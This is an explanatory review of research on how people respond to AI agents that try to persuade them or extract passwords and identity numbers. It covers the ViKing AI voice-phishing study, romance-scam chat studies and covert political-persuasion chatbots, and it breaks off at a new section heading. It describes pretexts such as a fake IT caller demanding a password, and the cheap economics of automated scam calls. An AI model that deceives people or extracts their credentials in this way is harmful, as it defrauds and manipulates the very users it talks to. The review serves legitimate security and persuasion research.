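# How people respond to AI agents that try to persuade them or obtain their credentials

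## What counts as complying, and how studies measure it

A conversational agent is an AI system that talks with a person by text or voice. Examples include general assistants such as ChatGPT and the agents that shops, banks and clinics use to answer questions. The operator can give an agent a scripted goal, an aim fixed in advance that the agent pursues regardless of what the person wants. The goal might be to book an appointment, obtain a password, collect personal details, raise a donation or shift an opinion. Researchers have run experiments to find out how often people go along with agents that have goals like these.

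In an invented example, a woman opens a parcel company's chat window to ask where her package is. The agent replies that it is at the depot and will go out tomorrow, then asks for her date of birth to confirm the address. She asks what her birthday has to do with a parcel. The agent apologises, mentions that another customer's parcel went to the wrong door last week, and asks again. She types the date. The agent had already answered her question, but the operator wanted her date of birth. If she had changed the subject to opening hours, the agent would have answered and then asked for the date again.

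If the operator is a fraudster, this is social engineering, which means getting access, information or money by influencing a person instead of attacking a machine. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists some definitions that cover only tricking a person into revealing information and another that includes unauthorised access and fraud. The broader definition suits the experiments better, because some include requests to send money or install software. Phishing is social engineering through a message that appears to come from a trusted sender. CISA's *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, gives the example of an email that seems to come from a credit card company and suggests a problem with the account. Vishing is phishing by voice call, and internet telephony makes it easy to fake the caller's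 number.

The target is often a credential, meaning information that gives access to an account or proves identity. Internet2's *Credential*, a glossary entry from an American university network, divides credentials into things a person knows (a password), has (a hardware token) and is (a fingerprint). Agents mostly use conversation to obtain what people know, since people can say or type it.

Requests often carry cues that make refusal harder. An urgency cue suggests that delay will have bad consequences, and an authority cue suggests that the asker has the rank, office or expertise to make the request. The parcel agent had a little authority from the company's name but used no urgency cue. It could have added one by saying that the depot returns unconfirmed parcels at six o'clock. Employers try to counter such requests with security-awareness training, which is meant to help people recognise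 and resist social engineering. Many also test staff with harmless imitation phishing emails. Embedded training is training that employees see at the moment they fail one of these tests.

Records of real fraud are a poor guide to how often people comply. According to the University of Central Florida's *Why Do People Fall for Online Scams?*, the most vulnerable victims often never realise what happened to them. Fraud reports also leave out most of the people who hang up, so researchers can't calculate a compliance rate from them and run experiments instead.

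### Seven outcomes that headlines merge

Compliance means doing what the agent asks, rather than believing it or saying one would do it. A headline about people "falling for" an AI may be based on any of seven measurements, only some of which measure compliance.

Of the outcomes studies measure, changed belief is the furthest from action. Researchers ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation, how much they trusted the other party, or what they thought it was. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) asked listeners whether a voice was AI-generated, human or uncertain, and how confident they were. Such answers describe how an agent comes across, but a person can trust a caller and still refuse because company rules forbid the request, or distrust the caller and give in to end the call. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a romance scam study in which people chatted with partners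 for seven days, therefore scored trust and compliance separately. Belief is the right thing to measure when the operator wants to change an opinion, though a shift recorded minutes after a chat may fade, and it may not affect how someone votes or what they buy.

Stated willingness is a person's report that they would, or might, comply with a request they have only heard or read. It is useful for comparing two versions of a request, because whatever distorts the answers probably distorts both to a similar degree. It is a weak predictor of behaviour, because people answer at leisure with nothing at stake. *Psychological manipulation*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that most people underestimate how insecurely they will behave. People can also overestimate how readily they would comply. For example, someone who says they would send money to a relative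 in trouble might phone the relative first if they received a real request.

Studies can log clicks on a link automatically, without asking people what they did. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) used clicks to compare emails that AI systems and human experts had tailored to particular people. But some people click out of curiosity and then close the page, whereas a thief after passwords usually needs them to type something in. Click rates also depend heavily on the email. Researchers at NIST built the Phish Scale, which rates emails on 23 visible cues, such as typos or a generic greeting, and on how well the message fits the recipient's job. A fake invoice is a different test for an accounts clerk than for a physicist, so a click rate means little without details of the email and who received it.

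Disclosure is a form of compliance in which people give information, either real or invented for the study. Disclosure of invented data shows that a conversation can draw out something people had reason to guard, but not how hard they would guard their own passwords. Disclosure of real data comes closer to the harm, but "personal information" includes items that differ widely in sensitivity. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, counted the items that people gave a chatbot, using a list of 103 categories that included names, national identity numbers and credit card numbers. A count like that gives a hobby the same weight as an income. People also give false details, so Zhan and colleagues asked participants whether they had done so, then checked a sample of the answers against data the recruitment platform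 already held on them.

Installing an app is a stronger form of compliance than clicking, because it can give an outsider access to the whole computer. In one experiment that CREST describes, a stranger telephoned employees and talked them into downloading and installing a program. An installation at work doesn't show how the same people treat their own computers, since an employee may assume that the IT department would have blocked anything dangerous.

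Giving money has a visible cost, which researchers can measure by the amount given. The source of the money matters because people part with a bonus the study has just paid them more easily than with last month's wages. The purpose matters too, because a donor may knowingly give to a charity they approve of. A donation is therefore good evidence of persuasion but weaker evidence that the same person would pay a fraudster.

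### Four ways to run a study

University researchers normally need an ethics board to approve an experiment on people, and the board usually requires informed consent, which means participants know what they are joining. This makes deception hard to study, because people who know that a caller will try to trick them are on their guard. If a study also collects real credentials, such as working passwords, a leak would put every participant at risk. Researchers have developed four study designs to deal with these two problems.

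One method is role-play with invented secrets. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, considered it unethical to extract sensitive data from real people. They instead asked volunteers to play the secretary of a fictitious company and gave them a sheet of facts, some public (the address, the opening hours) and some sensitive (a password, a social security number, the chief executive's direct line). Each volunteer then took three calls from AI agents in random order. Two callers had innocent business and one was after a secret. The volunteers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had agreed there to accept studies that involve deception. Because the secrets were invented, the researchers could check exactly what each person gave away. But the volunteers had no real job to lose, and a person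 told to act professionally may take that to mean being helpful, so the study may overstate how readily people comply. It may also understate it, since people in an experiment may look for the trick.

A far cheaper method is to have people judge a recording or transcript. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 American adults this way. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) collected yes-or-no votes on emails, text messages and recorded calls in a laboratory. Every participant in a group gets the same material, nobody gives away a secret, and people can explain their answers. For example, one participant in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of tailored phishing emails, wrote that they would normally look in Microsoft Teams rather than click on a link to a document.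 However, this method measures stated willingness at best. It also leaves out the exchange that distinguishes an agent from a letter, because the listener cannot ask a question and the agent cannot answer it and try again.

Researchers can observe a real exchange by having participants talk to a live chatbot under authorised deception, in which an ethics board lets them withhold part of the truth until the end. Zhan and colleagues told their 502 participants only that the study concerned their experience of a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had instructions to collect personal details. Afterwards the researchers explained the purpose and let anyone withdraw their data without penalty. They ran the chatbots on university machines so that no outside company received the conversations, and they did not publish the dialogues because they could not reliably anonymise them. *Are You Sure?* (2026)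 argues for this kind of design in studies of assistants that act on a user's behalf. Its platform gives people realistic tasks without hinting that security is the subject, and researchers observe what they do. Participants still know that a research team runs the study, so some of their trust in the chatbot may be trust in the university.

In an unannounced test at work, the recipients have not agreed to take part. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which an automatic dialler rang the office phones of 3,000 university staff. The calls used fixed announcements, with no AI conversation, but the study clearly illustrates what this kind of test requires. A recipient who pressed 1 heard a request for the last four digits of their social security number, and then a debriefing in a researcher's own voice. The system stored only whether the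 person pressed any digit, not which one. In seven of the ten versions of the call, the caller claimed to be from the IRS, the US tax authority. The researchers had wanted to pose as the university's human resources department in the other three, but it objected to the use of its name, so they invented an office that sounded like part of it. Complaints came in, and the ethics board halted the calls for about twelve hours while it reviewed them.

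Those safeguards limit what researchers can learn. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have typed nonsense, or felt safe giving four digits when they would have refused to give all nine. They reached people at their own desks but could keep almost none of what those people typed, whereas Figueiredo and colleagues could inspect every character of a password because it gave no access to anything.

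### Reading the rates

Suppose 20 of 100 people comply with one agent and 30 of 100 with another. The second rate is higher by 10 percentage points (30 minus 20), or by 50 per cent, because 10 is half of 20. Both descriptions are correct, but the 50 per cent figure sounds much larger. A rise from 2 to 3 in 100 is also 50 per cent, though it is only one percentage point.

A confidence interval expresses how much a result might vary by chance from sample to sample. For a rate p among n people, a common approximation to the 95 per cent interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 30 of 100 people comply, the interval is roughly 21 to 39 per cent. If 300 of 1,000 comply, it is 27 to 33 per cent. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The 10-point gap between the two agents above, with 100 people each, has an interval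 from about −2 to 22 points, so the agents might be equally effective. Confidence intervals do not correct for a bad measure. If people misjudge their own behaviour, a larger sample narrows the interval but does not remove that error.

Some studies report an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who do not. If 30 of 100 people comply, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43, and if 20 of 100 comply, they are 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is then 1.7, although the compliance rate is only 1.5 times as high. The two figures are nearly equal when compliance is rare but can differ widely when it is common. Rates of 75 and 50 per cent give an odds ratio of 3, which does not mean "three times as many people", because the higher rate is still only 1.5 times the lower. Readers also need to know which group is the baseline. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*,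 a summary of the 4,100-person survey, reports the odds for each scam relative to those for a caller posing as MasterCard.

In the same survey, Heiding and colleagues count people who "would or might" comply, which groups "unsure" answers with "yes". In the invented figures below, 200 people hear each of two recordings.

| | Yes | Unsure | No | Rate counting "yes" only | Rate counting "yes" and "unsure" |
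|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | 12 | 28 | 160 | 6% | 20% |
| Recording B | 20 | 12 | 168 | 10% | 16% |

Counting "unsure" answers as compliance more than triples the rate for recording A and reverses the order of the two recordings. One argument for counting them is that a live agent would keep talking to a person who hesitates. But people also ring the bank or ask a colleague when they hesitate, and some who tick "unsure" may only mean that they cannot picture the situation. Publishing all three counts is safest.

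Live studies also have to decide how to classify ambiguous responses. In the role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues, some secretaries neither gave the secret nor refused it, but offered to transfer the call or told the caller to email the company. The researchers counted these calls as failed attacks, along with those in which the secretary gave false information. A hesitant person can therefore count towards compliance in a survey but against it in a role-play. Tu and colleagues counted everyone who pressed a digit except those who said that the call had not convinced them. They could also have counted everyone who pressed a digit, or only those who later said that the call had convinced them. They divided their count by the number of phones they rang, though most of the calls went to voicemail. If 1,000 calls reach 200 people and 20 comply, the rate is 2 per cent of calls but 10 per cent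 of conversations.

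## Three views of how vulnerable people are to AI agents

Researchers disagree about what the experiments imply for people outside them. Some think AI agents now win more trust and compliance than people do. Others think agents persuade about as well as people but are dangerous because each attempt costs so little. A third group doubts that people would behave in ordinary life as they do in a study. These views overlap, but the first draws on romance scams and policy debates, the second on phone fraud, and the third on political persuasion.

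### AI agents win more compliance than people do

Two research groups make the main case for this view, and they give different reasons. Gressel and colleagues, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, compared an AI agent with trained human partners in week-long chats. They think the agent did better because it came across as an attentive "good listener" and kept seeking conversation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

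1. People come to trust a partner who listens, remembers what they said and keeps in touch.
2. Developers train AI models to be friendly and supportive, and an agent can behave this way with every person for as long as the operator likes.
3. A human operator with dozens of chats open can't give each person that much attention.
4. So the agent wins more trust, and people who trust it are readier to do what it asks.

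The second premise is awkward for developers because, as the paper points out, scammers exploit the same qualities that make an assistant useful, such as empathy, helpfulness and memory.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it provides. An agent writes long replies almost instantly, so it fits more factual claims into a conversation than a person can type. In their experiments, conversations with more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. They leave open whether each claim adds a little, a longer list is likelier to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters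 they had coached.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If AI agents persuade mainly by listening, they should do well with short messages over many days, even with someone who has no interest in facts. If they persuade mainly through the volume of their claims, their advantage should shrink where they can't deliver many, such as on the phone, because an AI caller can't talk much faster than a human and still be understood. A request for a password also leaves little to argue about. The result from Hackenburg and colleagues is therefore good evidence that AI will win typed arguments about policy, but only weak evidence that it will obtain more passwords by phone.

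The listening explanation fits fraud better, but the human partners in that study were university recruits with brief training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers might do better. People who had worked inside scam compounds told them that the gangs have their most skilled human staff make the final push for money.

### The danger is the price of an attempt

Heiding and colleagues locate the main risk of present-day AI voice phishing in "the economics of automation". They don't think it depends on superhuman persuasion, though they don't rule that out for future systems. Their reasoning has three premises:

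1. A human caller can hold only one conversation at a time, and at American wages the calls cost more than they bring in.
2. The best AI voices persuade about as well as human ones.
3. AI calls are cheap enough to make a profit with several of the available models, and an operator can run many at once.

Fraud that used to lose money therefore becomes profitable. People then face more attempts, and more people lose money, even though nobody has become easier to fool.

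A low compliance rate is little reassurance, because fraud can be profitable even when few calls succeed. It is profitable when the share of calls that succeed is greater than the cost of a call divided by the value of a success. In a hypothetical case where each success brings in £100, a caller who spends £5 per call needs more than one success in 20 calls to make a profit. If each call costs 10p, the caller needs more than one in 1,000.

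Lower costs could also change whom scammers pursue. According to interviews by Gressel and colleagues, romance scammers drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply, because winning someone's trust takes weeks of work. An operator whose agents do that work for almost nothing has less reason to drop these people.

An agent that succeeds half as often as a person at a hundredth of the cost is still the better investment, so this argument holds even if AI performs somewhat worse than people. The comparison with American wages is weaker. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues, in interviews that ended in 2025, that cost was still the main barrier to full automation, because the labour of trafficking victims was cheaper than AI models. The economic case may therefore have been right about fraudsters in the United States but not about compounds in Myanmar. Gressel and colleagues expect falling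 AI prices to remove this difference.

### Study rates overstate what people do

The strongest published statement of the sceptical view comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use and had it argue covertly against their opinion on one policy. They conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate" the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. They argue that:

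1. A message changes someone's mind only if the person both receives it and accepts it.
2. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to have the persuasive conversation, so nearly everyone receives the message.
3. In ordinary use, people seldom raise the subject that the operator cares about.
4. A chatbot that keeps raising the subject itself becomes conspicuous, and users may abandon it.
5. A passing remark is less conspicuous but much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

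Most experiments therefore give a rate per conversation, and the rate per person approached will be lower if many people never enter one.

Other researchers make related points about exposure. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion examines attitude change "under enforced exposure". Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that a chatbot could win over a voter for less than a traditional campaign spends, even after paying to get people into the conversation. They still judged the present threat to democracies small, because campaigns would struggle to get enough people to talk to a chatbot. Joshua Kalla worked on both this paper and the covert chatbot experiment, so the two are not fully independent.

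Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, go further and doubt that people accept much of what they receive. They argue that people trust their own experience more than what others tell them, and are more likely to disbelieve true news than to believe false news. Campaigns that run against people's interests mostly fail. They suggest that fear of AI persuasion comes partly from the third-person effect, people's tendency to think others are more easily influenced than they are.

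All four works are about politics, and some of their arguments apply to fraud better than others. A chatbot with a political aim has to wait for a chance to bring up politics, but a fraudster calls and raises the subject immediately. People can still ignore the call or hang up, so the point about exposure partly holds.

The point about acceptance is weaker. Simon and Altay argue that AI can polish a message but can do little to make its source more trustworthy. An impostor can get around this by using a bank's name or imitating the voice of the target's daughter. The impostor can also present the request as being in the target's own interest, such as a step to protect their account. And a thief can profit from deceiving one person, while a campaign has to persuade many voters to win. However, people have more reason to guard a password than an opinion on economic policy.

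Studies can also underestimate how vulnerable people are. Velez and colleagues note that experiments usually put people in front of an unfamiliar chatbot for a single conversation. A commercial assistant may have a lot of information about its user and months to persuade them. Researchers who find large effects also accept some of the sceptics' argument. Gressel and colleagues say that they required participants to chat every day, so their study can't show how many people would otherwise have stopped replying. Hackenburg and colleagues say that long typed conversations like theirs are hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part.

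### Training people or redesigning systems

Within each of the three views, researchers also disagree about how to protect people. Some want to teach people to resist, and others want to change the systems around them so that a mistake is less likely or does less harm.

The case for training is that fraudsters change their stories more often than their methods, so a person who knows the methods can stop and check even when the story is new. The researchers who ran the 4,100-person voice phishing survey want public campaigns to teach people to recognise manipulative conversation, which they think is more useful than teaching them to spot synthetic speech. Orchinik and Rand, whom Velez and colleagues cite, titled their 2026 paper *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

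Researchers who favour design-based protections doubt that manipulation always contains a sign people could recognise. Gressel and colleagues point out that most of a romance scam consists of friendly, individually harmless messages. They want software that examines whole conversations for suspicious patterns, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money. They also want stronger rules on AI disclosure and tools that help people test whether a conversation partner is human. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell an AI persuader's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. They conclude that accuracy will depend more on whoever builds and deploys the AI than on its audience. Velez and colleagues propose independent audits, because a chatbot's covert persuasion leaves traces in its replies.

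Those measures aim to catch or restrain the agent. Others are designed to limit the damage, on the assumption that somebody will eventually comply. For example, an employer can make a stolen password useless without a hardware token, or require two people to approve a large payment.

A simple calculation supports this approach for large organisations. Suppose each of *n* employees independently has a probability *p* of giving a caller a password that opens the company's network. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 200 employees and a *p* of 2 per cent, that chance is about 98 per cent. If training halves *p* to 1 per cent, it is still about 87 per cent.

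Training helps more when each victim loses only their own money. If it halves the number of bank customers who send their savings to a fraudster, it roughly halves the losses. Redesign helps less in these cases, because a hardware token does not stop a customer who wants to make the payment. Engineers also cannot make a changed opinion harmless in the way that a token makes a stolen password harmless. The case for redesign is therefore strongest for credentials, and training matters more where the person makes the final decision.

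If people are hard to persuade, as the sceptics argue, they are probably hard to train as well. Simon and Altay point out that campaigns telling people to stop smoking achieve little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. Security-awareness training also tries to change behaviour by telling people things.

### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to eight questions that experiments can at least partly answer:

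1. **How often do people give an AI caller a password or an identity number?** The economic argument needs only a modest rate. The sceptics would expect the rate to fall as the test comes closer to a real call.
2. **Do people disclose more to a chatbot or assistant with a hidden goal, and do they notice?** Velez and colleagues would expect a persistent agent to give itself away, while Gressel and colleagues would expect a warm one to escape suspicion.
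3. **Do AI agents obtain more than human callers and texters?** This is where the claim that agents are better persuaders conflicts most directly with the claim that they are merely cheaper.
4. **Does an agent that can change opinions also get people to give money or buy things?** If facts do the persuading, the advantage may not extend to requests that turn on feeling or habit.
5. **How much do urgency and authority add?** If a short cue does most of the work, a fraudster needs neither a patient listener nor a stream of facts, and cheap calls will be enough.
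6. **Does recognising an AI protect people?** Disclosure rules protect people only if those who know they are talking to an AI become harder to persuade.
7. **How much of the effect survives in ordinary life?** The sceptics' case depends on how many people would ignore the agent or leave before it made its request.
8. **Does security-awareness training lower compliance, and for how long?** Even a large effect may not protect a company that one password can open.

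## AI callers that ask for passwords and identity numbers

The fullest evidence on whether people give secrets to an AI caller comes from the role-play in which volunteers acted as a company secretary. The final version of that study is *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), and its AI caller is named ViKing. Of the 240 people who took ViKing's calls, 124 (52 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 45 to 58) gave away the secret it was after.

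Each volunteer took three calls without being told that the callers were AI. In the two innocent calls, a courier wanted details for a delivery and another company's representative asked about a partnership. The malicious caller posed as the head of a partner firm who urgently needed the chief executive's direct number, an IT specialist who needed the secretary's password for a compulsory security update, or a human resources employee who needed the secretary's social security number for an audit of staff records. The researchers read the transcript of every malicious call and counted the attack as a success only if the volunteer had given the secret on the sheet.

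They ran the experiment four times, with 60 new volunteers each time, and strengthened the instructions at each step:

- **Level 1:** play a secretary and be professional.
- **Level 2:** secretaries should not give sensitive or confidential information to unknown callers.
- **Level 3:** the same warning with examples, including direct phone numbers, social security numbers and passwords.
- **Level 4:** a video that repeated the warning and added that phone fraudsters had already targeted the company.

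The paper breaks down the failed calls by secret and warning level. Subtracting them from the 20 people in each cell gives the number who disclosed:

| Warning level | Chief executive's number | Social security number | Password | All three | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| 2 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| 3 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 | 38% |
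| 4 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| All levels | 49 of 80 (61%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 35 of 80 (44%) | 124 of 240 | 52% |

People disclosed the phone number most often and the password least often. Each secret had its own caller and story, so the difference may come from the story as much as from the secret. A technical fault also lowered the password rate. ViKing sometimes mistook a pause for the end of an answer and interrupted people who were spelling out a password or reading a long number in bursts. This happened in only 15 malicious calls, but password calls with the fault were more likely to fail to get the password.

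### How much each warning helped

Figueiredo and colleagues summarised the effect of the warnings with a logistic regression, a method that fits a straight line to the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds of disclosure) = *a* + *b* × level

The estimate of *b* was −0.642, so each step up in warning multiplies the odds of disclosure by e^(−0.642), or about 0.53. Three steps multiply the odds by 0.53³, or about 0.15. The raw counts show the same change, with odds of 46/14 (3.29) at level 1 and 20/40 (0.5) at level 4. The disclosure rate fell by a little over half, from 77 to 33 per cent.

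A single coefficient means that every step lowers the odds by the same proportion. The fitted rates are about 74, 60, 44 and 29 per cent, close to the observed 77, 58, 38 and 33. But the observed odds fell by more than half at each of the first two steps and by only a fifth at the last. That last step is a difference of three people in 60, with an interval from about a 12-point increase to a 22-point decrease. The study therefore can't show that hearing about earlier attacks helped more than a list of what to protect did on its own.

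The list seems to have mattered most for the phone number. The general warning at level 2 reduced the number of people who disclosed the password from 14 to 8, but the number who gave out the phone number only fell from 18 to 17. Once the instructions named direct phone numbers as sensitive, that number fell to 8, which accounts for nine of the twelve fewer disclosures at level 3 than at level 2. This is likely because people already think of a password as secret, whereas giving out a phone number is an ordinary part of a secretary's job. The groups are small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

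The researchers ran the four groups one after another instead of assigning people to warnings at random, so the groups could have differed in other ways, such as who was on the recruitment site that week. Only a large difference of that kind could produce the whole fall from 77 to 33 per cent.

### Refusing, deferring and staying on the line

Of the 116 calls that failed, volunteers refused in 61 and deferred in 48, either offering to transfer the call or asking the caller to email the company. Volunteers gave false information in three calls, and the other four failed because of software faults.

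The balance between refusing and deferring changed with the warnings. Six people refused and six deferred at level 1, five refused and 16 deferred at level 2, and 25 refused and 11 deferred at level 3. People who had only a general rule may have passed the request to somebody else because they were unsure whether the rule covered it, while people with a list could see that it was covered.

A deferral protects the secret only if the next person also refuses, because a fraudster could accept the transfer or call back. ViKing hung up when people deferred because the researchers had told it not to press too hard. In pilot calls, it had insisted for so long that the calls became expensive.

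One published transcript shows how much a result can depend on the definition of failure. A volunteer called Katie, who had received the strongest warning, told the human resources caller that she couldn't give her social security number over the phone. The agent offered to email her instructions for entering it on a secure company website instead, and she thanked it and accepted. Under the researchers' rule this was a failed attack, because she never said the number, but in a real fraud the email would have been the next stage.

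Criminals already combine phone calls with phishing pages. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, describes the breach of Odido, a Dutch telecoms company. A human caller rang a customer support agent, captured the agent's credentials with a phishing page, and stole the personal information of more than six million people. Getting someone to type a password into a page also avoids the trouble ViKing had with spelling.

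Longer calls succeeded less often. The researchers describe the effect as slight, but their coefficient of −0.0224 is per second, so an extra 30 seconds lowers the log-odds of disclosure by 0.67, which roughly halves the odds. Successful malicious calls averaged 92 seconds, and the reported averages imply that failed ones averaged about 127 seconds.

Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice the deception. That happened in at least one call, when a volunteer asked the supposed partner for the chief executive's name, heard an invented one and hung up. But objecting could also be what makes a call longer, since a call ends quickly when the person complies at once and the agent gets the information. The result is therefore poor evidence that stalling a caller protects anyone, and it doesn't contradict the idea that an agent can build trust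 over days of chat.

Some people disclosed information despite feeling uneasy. One volunteer, who worked for an IT company, gave ViKing the chief executive's direct number, but later wrote that their real employer never gives that number out and added, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing." In the questionnaire, 35 per cent said they had felt "somewhat obliged or interested" when deciding what to share. Those who disclosed also tended to rate the caller as more credible, though the questions referred to "the caller" when each person had just spoken to three.

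After learning that the callers were AI, 82 per cent of people said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 43 people said they had suspected it later or not at all, at least 81 of the 124 who disclosed information must have said they suspected it early. People may remember suspicions they didn't have, particularly after a researcher has told them the caller was AI.

### No obvious type of victim

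Figueiredo and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of age, gender, education or profession, and concluded that people of all kinds are vulnerable. The sample can rule out large differences between some groups but is too small to show that all groups are alike. In the preprint, 67 of 135 women (50 per cent) and 53 of 97 men (55 per cent) disclosed information. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about 8 points higher among women to 18 points higher among men.

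Age came closest to statistical significance, but only two of the 240 volunteers were over 65, so the study provides little evidence about older people. The volunteers were also recruited through a website, and 95 per cent rated themselves as at least competent with technology. People who rarely use a computer may respond differently to a caller who claims to be from IT support.

### How far to trust the rates

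The invented secrets and the helpful role matter most at level 1, where the instructions asked only for professional behaviour. The 77 per cent figure therefore partly reflects how people interpret "professional". The later levels are better evidence because the volunteers had an explicit reason to refuse.

Volunteers at level 3 received the warning only minutes before the call. Most of them withheld their information, but one, Xavier, spelled out his password for the AI agent posing as IT staff, even though he had just been told that passwords were sensitive. An employee who had the same instruction months ago might be less careful than this group. The fall from 77 to 33 per cent is therefore probably closer to the most a warning can achieve than to the lasting effect of a training course.

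Recruitment may also have skewed the sample. Of the 1,099 people the study drew, 781 (71 per cent) left without submitting anything. The researchers don't know why. Judging by their logs, many had probably opened several studies at once to reserve places, which would be harmless. But the first page asked for a working phone number, and if that put off the more suspicious people, those who stayed were easier targets than average. The researchers also removed 20 people who let a call go to an answering machine. A fraudster would count those calls as failures, and including them lowers the overall rate from 52 to 48 per cent.

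The preprint had no human callers for comparison. For the published version, Figueiredo and colleagues hired a professional ethical hacker, who is paid to test security by attacking it. The hacker rang 20 new volunteers who had been given the strongest warning, asked for their social security number, and got it from 10 of them. ViKing had got it from 8 of 20. The researchers take this as a sign that an AI caller can perform about as well as a professional. But with so few people, the interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 21 points in ViKing's favour to 41 in the hacker's. The hacker's results do show that the role-play was fairly easy for a skilled human too, so the high rates are probably due in good part to the setting.

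Invented secrets, a helpful role and self-selected volunteers raise the disclosure rate, while a caller that interrupts, doesn't press hard and never calls back lowers it. There is no sound way to correct for these errors and estimate the rate in real offices.

A malicious call cost about $0.39, or $0.50 per disclosure at level 1 and $1.16 at level 4. The strongest warning therefore more than doubled the cost per disclosure, but that cost was still trivial compared with what a working password can be worth. These figures cover only the calls, and a criminal would also have to find suitable people to ring and turn what they disclosed into money. Even if real employees disclosed a tenth as often as the volunteers at level 4, the calls would cost less than $12 per disclosure, which fits the argument that AI callers are dangerous because they are cheap.

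### Live calls since ViKing

ViKing's rates come from an early system that ran on a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, with separate software to transcribe the volunteer's speech and speak the replies. In a quarter of the calls, it paused for more than 2.1 seconds on average before answering. It once introduced itself by the volunteer's name, and it occasionally read out an unfilled placeholder from its instructions instead of the chief executive's name. Volunteers who found the voice realistic were somewhat more likely to have disclosed information, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2). Figueiredo and colleagues expect newer models, which can take in and produce speech directly, to make such calls more realistic and effective. The survey of 4,100 Americans used several newer voices, but not in live calls.

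Some later tests involved live calls. At DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2024, an AI caller competed against two experienced human social engineers. Each side had 22 minutes to call people who weren't expecting it. *Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing* (Carpenter, 2024) reports that the AI collected 17 pieces of information and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450 because they sought the more valuable items first. IT Brew's *DEF CON's vishing competition shows off social engineering tricks* (2024) also describes a narrow human win.

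These targets were at least real people who weren't playing a role, and according to Carpenter none of them hesitated with the AI. But he helped to build it, and his employer sells security training. He doesn't list what the pieces of information were or how many people refused, so the contest provides no compliance rate, for passwords or anything else. DEF CON's Battle of the Bots doesn't provide one either. In DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, the winning firm says it used off-the-shelf technology, which suggests that such callers are easy to build but is little evidence of how people respond to them.

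*It Really Worked!* describes simulated scam calls that used a cloned familiar voice and a trusted caller ID. The 14 participants were seven pairs of people who knew each other. The researchers wanted to learn how such a call feels and how people respond to it. Fourteen people are enough for that, but too few to estimate a compliance rate precisely. If half had complied, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have run from about 24 to 76 per cent.

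In the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *National Simulated Scams Exercise*, members of the public signed up to receive robocalls from fake government officials at some point between March and August 2026. Gonzales (2026), in *Singapore Is Literally Training People to Get Scammed*, calls the exercise AI-enabled, but the agency's own description mentions only robocalls, which need not involve any conversation with an AI. The timing is better than ViKing's because a person who registered in February and got the call in July had months to forget about it. A compliance rate from such people would be a better measure of everyday alertness than one taken minutes after a warning. However, they had all volunteered for an anti-scam exercise, and the agency had advised them to treat every unexpected call as a scam.

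Tests inside organisations seem to produce much lower figures. Keepnet, which sells simulated phishing calls, advises employers to compare their results with a median of about 2 per cent, from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The gap between that figure and the 33 per cent for ViKing's most strongly warned volunteers looks like good support for the sceptics, who expect compliance to fall as tests become more realistic.

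The two numbers measure different things, however. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* refers to clicks and continued conversations in voice and text message simulations, not to disclosed passwords. The median also covers phone-based tests in general, so it doesn't show how often AI callers in particular succeed. If it includes employees who never answered, the rate among those who did was higher.

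Large organisations would be exposed even if only a small share of calls succeeded. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describes an extortion campaign in which callers tricked their way into dozens of organisations during 2025, in part by persuading employees to hand over credentials. Nobody knows how many other employees hung up, so the success rate per call is unknown.

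## Chatbots and assistants with a hidden goal

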